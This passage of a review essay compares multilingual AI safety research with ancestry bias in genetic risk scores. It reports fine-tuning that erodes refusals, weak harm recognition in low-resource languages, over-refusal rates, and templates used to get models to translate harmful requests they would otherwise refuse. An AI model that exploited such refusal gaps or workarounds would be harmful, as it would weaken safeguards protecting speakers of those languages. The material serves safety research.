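Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, give a real example that doesn't involve language differences. They fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary data such as general instructions and maths problems, producing 138 new versions. In 84 of these, harmful compliance rose by at least 10 percentage points. In those versions, the gap between harmful and harmless scores just before the answer begins shrank to about half its original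 size, and the original cut-off typically missed 39% of harmful requests. Yet the AUC stayed above 0.98 in every version.

This can reconcile the two studies on results like Twi's, of 4% or 9%, but it can't explain the negative results. If harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC on the same scores should normally be below 0.5. The studies must therefore be measuring different things in the three conflicting cases.

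The most likely cause is the harmless text. Aziz and colleagues translated the same harmless requests into every language. Oppong and colleagues used different sources for English and the African languages, and their Twi examples came from a collection of parallel sentences for translation. Their difference between harmful and harmless averages therefore includes differences in style, which may not match across languages.

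Suppose one number in the activations tracks harm and another tracks style. In English, harmful questions score 3 higher than the harmless text on harm and 4 higher on style, so r_E is (3, 4). In Amharic, they score 3 higher on harm but 3 lower on style, so r_A is (3, −3). The retained signal is (9 − 12)/25, or −12%, even though the harm signal is as strong as in English.

The choice of layer could matter too. Aziz and colleagues used the layer where the direction most affected refusal, layer 10 in Llama and layer 15 in Qwen, while Oppong and colleagues used layer 16 for both. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that harm signals concentrate in late layers and that the details differ by model, so Llama's results may depend on which layer is used. Layer choice is a weaker explanation for Qwen, where the two layers are adjacent.

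"The last token" can mean either the last word of the request or a formatting marker that follows it, and Cao and colleagues found that measurements at these two positions gave very different results. At the last word of the request, the gap between harmful and harmless requests was as large as before fine-tuning, even in a version of the model that complied with 92% of harmful requests.

The requests also differ. The set that Oppong and colleagues translated includes a question about suing a competitor for defamation and a request to prescribe antidepressants. A model could reasonably treat both as less harmful than instructions for an attack. Nobody has yet run both measures on the same requests, layers and tokens.

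### A harder test of recognition

Separating requests for bombs from requests for recipes doesn't require much understanding of harm. Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, repeated the usual comparison and then tried XSTest, a set in which the harmful and harmless prompts have similar wording. They trained classifiers on English activations and tested them in nine other languages. These are some of the AUCs for Qwen2.5-7B:

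| Language | Clearly different harmless requests | Similar-looking harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The Amharic result could be chance. A second model, Aya-Expanse-8B, showed much the same pattern, with an AUC of 0.547 in Amharic.

Translation errors could produce this pattern by blurring the distinction between similar prompts. But the AUC dropped by 0.21 in Telugu and only 0.04 in Arabic and 0.02 in Vietnamese, even though the three languages' translations scored about equally on an automatic quality check. That check compares wording after translating back into English, so it could miss a small error that changes whether a request is harmful. The effect of a language's resource level also became too uncertain to distinguish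 from zero once the researchers controlled for translation quality and the number of pieces the tokenizer splits each word into.

XSTest uses different harmful prompts as well as different harmless ones, so the drop doesn't come from harder harmless requests alone. The results still seriously challenge the claim that recognition is fully preserved in low-resource languages. They are also compatible with a successful repair, since a weak signal can be enough to distinguish a request for bomb instructions from a request for a recipe. Aziz and colleagues tested their repair against ordinary harmless requests, so we don't know how often the repaired models would refuse an Amharic speaker who asks how to kill a Python process.

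This problem also occurs in English. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tested classifiers on 450 pairs of requests, each pairing a harmful request with a harmless one about the same topic. Balani and Panda report that the AUC fell from above 0.99 on ordinary data to between 0.59 and 0.69 on the matched pairs, across three families of models. The classifiers were trained on ordinary data, where topic and wording are enough to identify most harmful requests.

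### Training the pathways that languages share

Miao, Qiu and colleagues (*Who Bridges Safety?*, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce refusals. They scored each neuron (a single number in the model's intermediate calculations) on how much it contributed to refusing harmful requests and, separately, to giving ordinary answers. In each layer, they kept the neurons that were in the top 3% for refusals but not in the top 3% for ordinary answers.

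They then linked neurons in neighbouring layers if the two tended to be active together on harmful requests, or if changing one altered the other. The resulting chains are a language's safety pathways. Each of the nine other languages shared some pathways with English, and models tended to be safer in those that shared more. Disabling the shared pathways made the models much less safe, while disabling random ones made little difference.

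To strengthen these pathways, the researchers trained the models on harmful requests paired with safe answers, in English and in translation. They updated only the parameters on the English safety pathways, less than 1% of the total. For comparison, they trained the same number of random pathways and also used LoRA, a standard method that trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows average compliance with harmful MultiJail requests across 12 languages.

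| Model | Before training | Random pathways | LoRA | English safety pathways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.9% | 9.6% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31.9% | 9.0% | 5.9% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 26.9% | 24.9% | 8.3% |

Miao and colleagues conclude that where in the model training takes place matters more than how many parameters it changes. This is clearly true only for Qwen3. In Llama, training random pathways achieved 85% of the improvement, so most of the improvement came from the data. In Gemma, LoRA did equally well. The study also reports a different starting rate for Qwen3 elsewhere, 15.2%, which would make its improvement much smaller.

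The researchers also derived an approximate formula for how one small training step changes the error on safe answers in another language:

change in error ≈ −η × (g_E · g_L + α × g_L · g_L)

Here η is the step size, and α is the weight on examples in the other language. g_E and g_L list the changes that the English and other-language examples would each make to the parameters on the shared pathways. If these changes are similar, g_E · g_L is positive and English training makes the model safer in the other language. If instead g_E · g_L is −2 and g_L · g_L is 5, English examples alone would make the model less safe in the other language, but adding that language's examples with α = 1 would give a total of −2 + 5 = 3 and make the model safer.

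The experiments fit this account. With English examples alone, harmful compliance on MultiJail was 3.9% in Gemma and 23.4% in Qwen3. Adding examples in the other languages reduced these rates to 2.3% and 8.3%.

Training also helped in languages it did not include. The researchers trained Gemma five times, each time omitting one of Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian and Nepali, and tested it in the omitted language. Average harmful compliance on MultiJail fell from 10.1% to 3.9%. Since Gemma also did well with English examples alone, Qwen3 would have been a harder test.

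Over-refusal stayed low on XSTest, although it rose from 1.6% to 5.6% in Qwen3. XSTest is in English, and the study's multilingual check used general-knowledge questions, which rarely look dangerous. The effect on harmless but dangerous-looking requests in low-resource languages is therefore unknown, as it is for the repair by Aziz and colleagues.

### How far the comparison with causal variants holds

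Researchers who study activations want to find what makes a model refuse, rather than the English phrases that usually accompany harm, much as geneticists use fine-mapping to find causal variants among correlated markers. A harmfulness direction starts out as a correlate, like a marker. If most harmful requests in a dataset begin with "write a guide to" and most harmless ones don't, the direction will partly track that phrase.

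Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones can help show whether a model recognises harm or only reacts to alarming words. XSTest includes such requests, which weakens the link between alarming words and harmful intent. Data from a second ancestry similarly help geneticists tell a causal variant from the neighbouring variants often inherited with it. On this test, the harm signal in Amharic seems to track alarming words more than harmful intent.

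AI researchers have an advantage over geneticists here, because they can change a model's activations directly and observe the effect. Refusals increased when Aziz and colleagues added their direction, and models became less safe when Miao and colleagues disabled the pathways they studied. Both results are evidence that these parts of a model affect refusal, but they don't prove that the model recognises harm, because adding a direction that controls only refusal would also produce refusals.

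A harmfulness direction is also less stable than a causal variant, which is at the same position in everyone's genome whichever study finds it. The direction depends on the requests, layer and token that the researchers chose, so two studies of the same model in the same language can reach different results about whether it exists.

All the multilingual results come from open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which often don't understand the requests. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) asked models to summarise in English the goal of harmful requests. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified 99.2% of the goals when the requests were in English, but 10.0% to 48.4% in four lower-resource languages. The study's other groups of models identified 60.1% to 94.7% in those languages. Models that understand more may have less trouble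 recognising harm in low-resource languages, but they can also give more useful answers when they fail to refuse.

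## Experiments that change the mix of training data

Geneticists and AI developers can test the effects of skewed data by changing the mix of people or languages in a training set. These experiments can show how much data an underrepresented group needs, and whether data from the majority improve or worsen results for that group.

### Small African-ancestry samples against large European ones

Lehmann, Mackintosh and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal strategies for learning multi-ancestry polygenic scores vary across traits*, compared scores trained on different numbers of African-ancestry and European-ancestry people. They worked from individual genomes instead of published association results, so they could choose who went into each training set. They estimated all the variants' weights together with the LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of them to zero.

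The researchers began with simulated genomes. Each trait had a heritability of 0.3 and 100 causal variants, all of them in the data. They measured the predictive gap, which is heritability minus the share of variation that a score explains, so a perfect score has a gap of zero. The table shows the gap in people of African ancestry when the causal effects in the two populations had a correlation of 0.7.

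| African-ancestry people in training | European-ancestry people in training | Reweighted? | Predictive gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 18,000 | No | 0.21 |
| 2,000 | 18,000 | Yes | 0.15 |
| 4,500 | 18,000 | No | 0.15 |
| 4,500 | None | No | 0.10 |
| 18,000 | 18,000 | No | 0.06 |
| 18,000 | 18,000 | Yes | 0.04 |

With 2,000 African-ancestry participants, the gap for Europeans was only 0.03. Reweighting, which makes errors on African-ancestry participants count for more during training, helped about as much as recruiting 2,500 more African-ancestry participants. But with those 2,500 included, leaving out all 18,000 Europeans brought a further improvement almost as large.

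Reweighting makes the result depend heavily on a few people, which reduces the effective sample size. If the two groups count equally in total, each of the 2,000 African-ancestry participants counts nine times as much as each European. A standard formula for the effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it gives 36,000²/180,000, so the 20,000 participants are equivalent to about 7,200 equally weighted ones. When effects were nearly the same in both populations, very heavy reweighting widened the gap again. Ben-David and colleagues' theory predicts this kind of trade-off between relevant data and plentiful data.

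Lehmann and colleagues then studied 15 real traits in UK Biobank, which has about 6,000 participants of African ancestry. They held the number of Europeans at about 50,000 and raised the number of African-ancestry participants from zero to about 4,700. Accuracy in people of African ancestry rose for five traits, including height and the average size of red blood cells, and stayed about the same for the other ten.

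Next they kept the 4,700 people of African ancestry and added Europeans until Europeans made up 90% of the training set. In people of African ancestry, this clearly improved the score's accuracy for only two traits, height and average platelet size, and reduced it for three red blood cell traits. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, a larger European sample had raised accuracy by the same proportion in every group, but the training data in those simulations included no people of African ancestry whose data could be diluted.

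The last comparison set about 5,000 African-ancestry participants against about 300,000 Europeans. The researchers sorted 13 of the 15 traits by which training set worked better in people of African ancestry:

| Better training set | Traits |
|---|---|
| 5,000 African-ancestry people | Average red blood cell size, variation in red blood cell size |
| Little difference | Hypothyroidism, atrial fibrillation, diverticular disease, count of immature red blood cells |
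| 300,000 Europeans | Height, body mass index, average platelet size, asthma, three white blood cell traits |

"Little difference" may just mean that none of the scores worked. UK Biobank has only 124 people of African ancestry with hypothyroidism and 125 with atrial fibrillation, which is very few for training or testing a score. Where the European score was the most accurate, it still predicted poorly. For height, it explained about 8% of the variation in people of African ancestry, compared with 25% in the admixed American group.

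Reweighting helped much less with the real traits than in the simulations. For the two traits where the small African-ancestry sample gave better predictions, reweighting improved the mixed score moderately, but never beyond the score trained on that sample alone.

Allele frequency explains part of the difference between traits. For red blood cell size, variants with a frequency below 5% in Europeans accounted for more than half of what the African-ancestry and mixed scores explained. A few thousand African-ancestry participants were enough to find these variants, which suggests that their effects are large. The height scores relied on variants that are common in both groups, so 300,000 Europeans were more informative. The best score also varied by ancestry. For red blood cell size, the European score beat the matched one in the admixed American, South Asian and Middle Eastern groups, whose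 matched samples ranged from under 1,000 people to about 6,000.

### Gains from diverse cohorts

The most encouraging result from a large diverse cohort comes from the Global Lipids Genetics Consortium, which pools studies of blood fats from around the world. *Implicating genes, pleiotropy, and sexual dimorphism at blood lipid loci* reports that the consortium's polygenic score for LDL cholesterol was most informative when it used data from all ancestries, and that this version worked equally well in European-ancestry Americans, African-ancestry Americans and people in Africa.

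*An approach to identify gene-environment interactions and reveal new biological insight* reports that the consortium's data cover 1.32 million people of European ancestry, 146,000 East Asian, 99,000 African or admixed African, 48,000 Hispanic and 41,000 South Asian. People of African ancestry are only 6% of the total, but there are nearly five times as many of them as in the African-ancestry stroke study that produced scores with no detectable association in All of Us.

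LDL cholesterol is also an unusually favourable trait, because a few variants have large effects on it. For kidney function, a less favourable trait, the score that Kamiza and colleagues built from a million people of all ancestries had no detectable accuracy in Malawi.

Results for lipids vary within Africa too. *Transferability of genetic risk scores in African populations* looked for the best training data for predicting blood fats there. The review *Cross-population applications of genomics to understand the risk of multifactorial traits* reports that lipid scores trained on African Americans were far more accurate in African populations than scores trained on Europeans, but also much more accurate in South African Zulus than in Ugandans. Scores trained on data from a continent's diaspora can therefore still predict poorly in parts of that continent.

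Other programmes are collecting data from a wider range of people. Most participants in All of Us come from communities neglected in genomics research, according to *Integrative multi-omics and network biology in cardiovascular disease*. *Fast analysis of biobank-size data and meta-analysis using the BGLR R-package* combines data from between 11,000 and 57,000 Hispanic participants in All of Us, depending on the trait, with data from about 12,000 people in a dedicated Hispanic cohort and from the Europeans in UK Biobank. *The Inclusion of Underrepresented Populations in Cardiovascular Genetics and Epidemiology* describes a New Zealand heart-disease biobank with Māori, Pacific and Indian participants. Recruitment figures for such programmes are much easier to find than measurements of the accuracy gained.

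### Dividing a recruitment budget

*Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) argues that when deciding whom to recruit next on a fixed budget, the most important consideration is how much each extra person would improve the model and at what cost. The paper criticizes two popular approaches, recruiting equal numbers from every group and recruiting in proportion to the population, for ignoring this.

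Cai and colleagues instead propose a greedy rule. The model builder first decides how much to value accuracy in each group. After each batch of data, the builder uses the last few batches to estimate how quickly accuracy is rising in each group, then collects the next batch from the group with the highest expected gain per dollar. They prove that this rule finds the best allocation if returns diminish and data from one group don't change how quickly other groups' data help.

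The test used simulated genomes of European and African descent, with a disease that affects 5% of each group. Treatment costs 5 units and is worth 100 to a person who would get the disease, so treating anyone whose risk is above 5% has a positive expected gain. Treating everyone gains nothing on average, because 0.05 × 100 − 5 = 0. Perfect prediction would gain an average of 4.75 units per person.

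The builder fitted a separate score for each group and could train on 5,000 samples in total, starting with 500 from each. With 500 samples, the score gained 1.69 units per person in the African-descent group and 0.16 in the European-descent group. With 5,000, the gains were 2.31 and 0.45. An extra sample from the African-descent group therefore tended to add about twice as much as one from the European-descent group.

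Recruiting in proportion to the American population produced a modest gain for the European-descent group but missed a large one for the African-descent group. Always recruiting from the group with the worse score did even more damage, because every recruit came from the European-descent group, long after adding more of them had stopped helping. The greedy rule came close to the best possible allocation across a wide range of weights the builder might give each group.

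Cai and colleagues warn that their simulation settings produced these learning curves. Real scores are usually most accurate for Europeans, the opposite of the simulated ranking. Recruiting where accuracy is lowest can be the opposite of recruiting where it rises fastest.

A second example in the same study allows for transfer between groups, which makes it more relevant to languages. A model must recognise deforestation in four countries. In three of them, a foreign image is worth 0.3 of a local one. In the fourth, local images are only half as informative, so a foreign image is worth 0.6 of a local one. The best plan is to buy images from only two countries. The model gets no images from the fourth country but still does better there than under equal sampling (17.3 against 16.7 on the study's scale), because buying fewer expensive images elsewhere leaves money for more data overall.

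### Safety training in 44 languages

The MSafeTemp dataset, whose translated tests showed large differences between models, also includes training data. Neuwinger and colleagues turned 2,000 harmful English requests into harmful and harmless prompts in 44 languages. They fine-tuned four small models on refusals and helpful answers, mixed with general instruction data. They then trained each fine-tuned model further with direct preference optimisation on answers sampled from it.

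The table gives results for the versions that already had chat training. Each cell shows the rate before the new training, after fine-tuning, and after preference optimisation. The first two columns cover prompts in 60 languages, built from a separate set of requests.

| Model | Harmful compliance | Over-refusal | School maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.3% → 3.0% → 1.4% | 10.3% → 13.4% → 6.3% | 63.3% → 50.3% → 51.4% |
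| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 2.3% → 3.0% → 1.3% | 23.2% → 13.5% → 6.0% | 80.2% → 72.8% → 72.4% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 21.5% → 4.3% → 2.9% | 2.7% → 28.4% → 19.8% | 83.0% → 75.6% → 76.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% → 1.7% → 2.0% | 4.5% → 14.1% → 5.3% | 84.0% → 67.9% → 68.5% |

All four models ended up answering fewer harmful requests. Both Apertus models also refused fewer harmless ones. Olmo became much safer, but also about seven times as likely to refuse a harmless request.

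All four models got worse at maths, by 7 to 16 percentage points, and three also lost 5 to 8 points on general knowledge. Neuwinger and colleagues suspect that their general instruction data and aggressive fine-tuning caused these losses, so better data and gentler fine-tuning might avoid some of them. On PolygloToxicityPrompts, which measures toxic text rather than compliance with requests, Apertus-8B and Llama did slightly worse after fine-tuning than before.

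Languages missing from the training data improved nearly as much as those in it. This is good evidence of cross-lingual transfer, though the test and training prompts came from the same template process, and the models may partly have learned to recognise that style. The baseline models also had no extra safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the 44 languages added. Miao and colleagues isolated the effect of adding other languages to English safety examples, which was large for Qwen3 and small for Gemma.

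Training on English data alone can sometimes reduce toxic output in other languages. In an early result, Li, Yong and Bach (2024), in *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, trained models on 24,576 English pairs of toxic and non-toxic text, then tested them in 17 languages, generating 25 continuations per prompt. For the small model mGPT, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic fell from 46.8% to 3.9%, with the smallest improvements in Hindi, Korean and Czech. The text also became less fluent. Avoiding toxic words is simpler to learn than refusing harmful requests, and Li and colleagues contrasted their result with the poor transfer that earlier studies had found for refusal.

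### How many languages a guard model needs

Guard models suit this kind of experiment because they only have to label text. In *CultureGuard*, Joshi, Paul and colleagues (2025) at NVIDIA built one by converting an English safety dataset into eight other languages. They measured it with the F1 score, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

An English-trained guard model built on the same underlying model averaged 64.2 across eight benchmarks. Training on plain translations raised the average to 81.7. To find out how many languages were needed, the researchers trained versions on 2 to 12 languages and tested each on harmful prompts in 17 languages.

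| Training languages | Languages added | F1, CultureGuard prompts | F1, PolyGuard prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | English, Hindi | 79.1 | 70.7 |
| 4 | Arabic, Japanese | 84.3 | 78.6 |
| 6 | Spanish, Chinese | 84.8 | 78.7 |
| 9 | German, French, Thai | 85.0 | 79.0 |
| 12 | Italian, Korean, Dutch | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Going from two training languages to four produced more than four fifths of the total improvement on both tests. The languages added after that were also in the tests, so with 12 training languages, the model had been trained on most of the 17 test languages. It still did hardly better than with four.

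Joshi and colleagues tried only one set of languages at each size, so Arabic and Japanese may have been lucky choices. None of the 17 is a low-resource language like Hausa or Amharic. The result supports covering a few varied languages before covering many, but it doesn't show that four are enough for the world's languages.

Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, tried to choose the languages more deliberately. They translated a set of harmful prompts into 100 languages and, for each language, averaged an existing multilingual model's representations of the prompts. They grouped languages with similar averages into eight clusters, then trained a small guard model on 13 well-resourced languages, one or two from each cluster.

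The larger version of CREST had an average F1 of 86.3 in English and 84.8 across 11 low-resource languages that were not in its training data. Closeness to English was again a poor predictor of performance. The lowest score was 82.6, in Icelandic, which is related to English and uses the Latin alphabet, while Javanese scored 86.3.

The study also tested how much a guard gains from training on the language it is tested in. A guard trained only on Hindi scored 83.9 in Assamese, compared with 84.7 for one trained on Assamese. In Sindhi, the Hindi-trained guard did slightly better than the Sindhi-trained one, scoring 86.1 against 85.6. Across Indian languages, the Hindi-trained guard averaged 85.6 and the Sindhi-trained guard averaged 78.0.

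On Indian languages, training on Hindi beat training on Chinese by 3.6 points, but on East and Southeast Asian languages, training on Chinese beat training on Hindi by only 0.8. Training on both beat training on either alone in both clusters, though the combined set may also have contained more examples. Bansal and Mishra didn't compare their 13 languages with 13 picked at random, so the clustering itself may have contributed little.

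F1 can also overstate the quality of a guard model that flags too much. HarmBench, one of the six benchmarks behind these averages, consists of harmful requests, so a model that flags everything gets a perfect score. On a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, the same model would score 67. CREST's larger version scored 70 on XSTest, where many harmless prompts look harmful, so it probably blocks many reasonable questions.

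### Fluency against refusal in Hausa

Translated examples can teach a model to refuse requests without teaching it to speak the language. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, studied this in Hausa, a major language of West Africa. They machine-translated 10,000 English safety examples, and human editors corrected 3,000 of them. They trained one version of Qwen2.5-7B on the corrected examples and another on all 10,000, then applied direct preference optimisation to both. They used Google's Gemini to judge the answers to 500 harmful prompts and 200 harmless ones.

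| Version | Judged safe on harmful prompts | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness, 0 to 1 | Language quality on harmful prompts, 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 9.6% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 corrected | 100% | 40.5% | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Fine-tuned, all 10,000 | 100% | 24.5% | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| 3,000, then preference optimisation | 100% | 11.0% | 0.26 | 0.02 |
| 10,000, then preference optimisation | 100% | 11.0% | 0.24 | 0.04 |

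The study calls the first column a refusal rate, which is misleading because the judge also counted harmless answers as safe. When asked in Hausa how to steal candles from a shop, for example, the original model described the shop without refusing, and the judge counted the reply as safe. Aziz and colleagues, who counted garbled replies as failures, found that the same model refused less than a third of harmful requests in other low-resource languages. A developer could therefore report almost perfect or very poor safety for similar behaviour, depending on the instructions to the judge.

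Fine-tuning taught the model to refuse in readable Hausa. The 7,000 uncorrected examples cut refusals of harmless prompts from 40.5% to 24.5% and improved the model's Hausa. The number of examples seems to have mattered more here than correcting them, but no version was trained on 10,000 corrected examples, so it is unclear how much the errors hurt performance.

Preference optimisation seems to have mostly undone the fine-tuning in Lemofouet and colleagues' experiment, although they conclude that it teaches a model when to refuse. After that step, every measure they report returned almost exactly to the original model's level, and the sample answers were again incoherent text with no refusal.

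An answer rated "helpful" can still be wrong. When asked about *dahu*, a food made from millet, one fine-tuned version of the model described an organisation that looks after animals, and the judge rated this answer high-quality and helpful.

### Covering tasks or covering languages

Developers with a limited budget can buy English examples of more tasks or more examples in other languages. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two options in 81 controlled training runs of decision models. These models give a probability for each possible answer to a question, such as whether a message is toxic or which tool to use.

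In one set of runs, Qwen3.8 was trained on 24,000 items and tested in Tamil on four tasks for which it had no Tamil training data. The table shows how Tamil accuracy changed when the training set included English examples of those tasks.

| Task, tested in Tamil | No examples of the task | English examples of the task |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.7% | 84.3% |
| Deciding when to call a tool | 70.7% | 91.3% |
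| Judging whether a search result is relevant | 93.7% | 67.0% |
| Recognising toxicity | 52.7% | 50.2% |

Training on English examples worked very well for two of the tasks. For search results, it sharply reduced accuracy in Tamil but changed accuracy in English by no more than 3 points, so a developer who tested only in English would have missed the harm. English toxicity examples didn't improve accuracy even in English, so the toxicity result doesn't show that a learned skill failed to transfer.

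Replacing 2,000 of the items with Tamil examples of other tasks raised Tamil accuracy on those tasks by about 8 points but barely improved mathematics or tool use. Task data and language data therefore had different effects.

The amount of language data needed depended on the starting model. Du and colleagues measured how far accuracy in each language fell below English, in percentage points:

| Model and language | No items in the language | 2,000 items | 8,000 items |
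|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8, Tamil | 19.6 | 13.9 | 11.9 |
| Qwen3.8, Swahili | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 4, Tamil | 4.6 | 4.8 | 5.4 |
| Gemma 4, Swahili | 6.5 | 6.7 | 6.0 |

For Qwen3.8, the first 2,000 Tamil items narrowed the gap by about 2.9 points per thousand items, and the next 6,000 narrowed it by only 0.3 points per thousand. The first 2,000 Swahili items gave a gain of about 1.4 points per thousand. If the gains are independent, following the greedy rule from the recruitment study would mean adding 2,000 Tamil items and then switching to Swahili. For Gemma 4, adding Tamil or Swahili items made no difference larger than the noise between runs.

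No mix of data brought Qwen3.8 close to Gemma 4 in Tamil. Before any of this training, the gap was already 21.4 points in Qwen3.8, compared with 3.9 in Gemma 4, so it came from pretraining. Starting from a better model would have done more for Tamil speakers than any of the 24,000-item mixtures.

### What translation saves and what it misses

A geneticist who needs African-ancestry data has to find people, obtain their consent, measure their traits and read their DNA. Duncan and colleagues called large studies in many populations the straightforward solution, "albeit expensive and time-consuming". Software cannot convert a European genome into a Yoruba genome that could be used to study the same question. The expense is spread over many uses, though, because one volunteer can contribute to studies of thousands of traits.

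An AI developer can translate existing prompts into other languages. Neuwinger and colleagues produced 1.8 million prompts from 2,500 English ones without human writers. Safety-trained models often refuse to translate harmful text, so Neuwinger and colleagues used templates that gave the translating model only the harmless part of each request. Joshi and colleagues used Google Translate, which doesn't refuse harmful text.

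Translation can also change how harmful a text is. In the Hausa study, machine translation softened harmful intent, and editors had to restore it. Removing such errors may help. When Joshi and colleagues filtered out translations that were poor or had changed a prompt's safety label, their guard model's average F1 rose from 83.1 to 84.2.

Machine-translated tests can make a model look better than it is. Du and colleagues gave 25 models the same questions, translated once by people and once by a language model. Accuracy was higher on the machine versions in all 23 combinations of benchmark and language. In Tamil reading comprehension, the gap with English was 15.3 points on the human translations and 6.2 on the machine ones. CREST's scores in low-resource languages and the MSafeTemp training results both come from machine-translated tests, so the real gaps between languages may be larger than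 these studies report.

Translating 2,000 English requests into 44 languages, however well, adds no new ideas, so the translations can't include a harm that nobody thought of in English. In a close parallel, geneticists discovered some variants only by studying neglected populations. *Diversity in Genomic Studies* cites variants in *APOL1*, which are linked to chronic kidney disease, and variants in *G6PD*, which can cause doctors to miss diabetes.

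Developers have tried to add local content automatically. Joshi and colleagues had a language model rewrite culturally specific English prompts before translation, so that a joke about one ethnic group would instead target a group that people mock in the target country. This raised average F1 by only 1.1 points, mostly from gains on two of the eight benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that rewriting English text under a fixed list of harms can miss harms that exist only in one culture. CREST's larger version, trained on translations alone, scored 57 on Cultural Kaleidoscope, a benchmark of region-specific harms, though some guard models from other developers scored lower.

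Local details expose different weaknesses. Neuwinger and colleagues compared generic and local versions of prompts, and about 45% of the failures that appeared with only one version appeared with the local one. But when a model adds the name of a local militia to a prompt, the prompt is still based on an American or European idea of what a dangerous request looks like.

In the Hausa study, the judge's instructions listed sensitive local topics, including conflicts between Fulani herders and farmers, extremism related to Boko Haram, and false claims about traditional medicine. The training prompts came from an English dataset, so they would include such topics only where an editor had adapted a prompt. Lemofouet and colleagues recommend writing safety data in African languages from the start. That requires finding and paying native speakers, which cancels some of the savings expected from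 translation.

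## Methods that transfer from well-covered to poorly covered groups

Recruiting a new cohort or paying native speakers to write safety data can take years. In the meantime, researchers try to make better use of data from the well-covered group. Geneticists combine association studies from several populations, and AI researchers use a model's behaviour in English to improve its refusals in other languages.

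### How PRS-CSx shares evidence between populations

PRS-CSx is one of the most widely used methods for building a polygenic score from several populations. It needs the published results of an association study in each population and a reference panel for each population's linkage disequilibrium.

The method gives every variant a separate effect in each population. It links these effects through a prior, which is an assumption about how large the effects are likely to be. The prior, which *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* summarises, is

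βⱼₖ ~ Normal(0, σ²ψⱼ / nₖ)

ψⱼ ~ Gamma(1, δⱼ), δⱼ ~ Gamma(½, Φ)

Here βⱼₖ is the effect of variant *j* in population *k*, nₖ is the number of people in that population's study, and σ² is the variance of the noise. The important term is ψⱼ, which has no *k* because all populations share it. A small ψⱼ shrinks the variant's effects close to zero in every population, while a large one barely shrinks them. The second line allows most variants to have a tiny ψⱼ and a few to have a large one. Φ controls the shrinkage across the whole genome.

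If a variant is uncorrelated with its neighbours, the method multiplies its raw effect estimate by ψ/(1 + ψ) to get the final one. Suppose that a study of 100,000 Europeans estimates a variant's effect at 0.020, more than six times its standard error, and a study of 10,000 Japanese people estimates it at 0.010, about the same size as its standard error. From the Japanese data alone, the method might set ψ to 0.25, which shrinks the Japanese estimate to 0.002. With both studies, it might set ψ to 9, which shrinks the Japanese estimate to 0.009 and the European one to 0.018.

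For correlated variants, PRS-CSx replaces this fraction with a matrix calculation that uses each population's own linkage disequilibrium.

The European study adds evidence that the variant matters, but it doesn't determine the size or direction of the Japanese effect. If the Japanese estimate had been −0.010, PRS-CSx would have shrunk it only to −0.009. But a large ψ also preserves noise. The Japanese estimate is unreliable because it is no bigger than its standard error, yet PRS-CSx kept 90% of it.

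The result is two sets of weights, and so two scores for each person. Analysts usually combine them using a tuning sample of people from the target group, whose traits they have measured:

final score = w_E × European score + w_J × Japanese score

If the best mix is 0.4 and 0.6, our variant's weight is 0.4 × 0.018 + 0.6 × 0.009 = 0.0126.

A simpler approach is to build each population's score separately and combine the scores only at this last step. The variant's weight in the Japanese score would then be 0.002, because the European evidence would be used only after that weight was set.

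### Scores for admixed genomes

PRS-CSx applies each set of weights to a person's whole genome, which is awkward for someone with recent African and European ancestors, whose chromosomes contain segments from both. GAUDI, which was designed for such people, gives a variant one weight on African segments and another on European segments, while pulling the two weights toward each other. If the weights are 0.3 and 0.1, the variant adds 0.4 to the score of a person with one copy on each kind of segment, and 0.2 to the score of a person with two copies on European segments. An ordinary score would add the same amount for both people, because each has two copies.

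Hou and colleagues found that causal effects are nearly the same on European and African segments. GAUDI can still help because most variants in a score are markers, and a marker can track its causal variant well on European segments and badly on African ones.

Krieger concludes that GAUDI improves prediction when effects differ between ancestral backgrounds, but describes it as complex, less standardised and still uncommon in clinical work. Using GAUDI also requires first working out the ancestry of each genome segment.

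### Comparisons between methods

No method is best for every trait. *Cross‐Ancestry Polygenic Prediction* compared seven methods, training them on up to 258,792 white British people and testing them on other Europeans, South Asians and people of African ancestry. For height and body mass index, the best were PRS-CSx and GBLUP, which assumes that every variant has a small effect. For cholesterol, which depends on fewer variants, the best were PolyPred, which is based on fine-mapping, and PRSice, which drops variants with weak associations. PRS-CSx did as well as these two on cholesterol when the training sample was larger.

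The study also found that a score could be more accurate if it used only variants whose estimated effects had the same direction in British and Japanese people. About 55% of 4.1 million shared variants met this condition for body mass index, and 52% did for cholesterol. Chance alone would give 50%, so for most variants even the estimated direction of the effect is close to a guess.

*An Integrative Polygenic and Epigenetic Risk Score for Overweight-related Hypertension* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods in Chinese people, using association results from about 450,000 Europeans and 150,000 Japanese people. The table shows the average R squared for body mass index and two blood pressure measures.

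| Method | First test group, 991 people | Second test group, 1,071 people |
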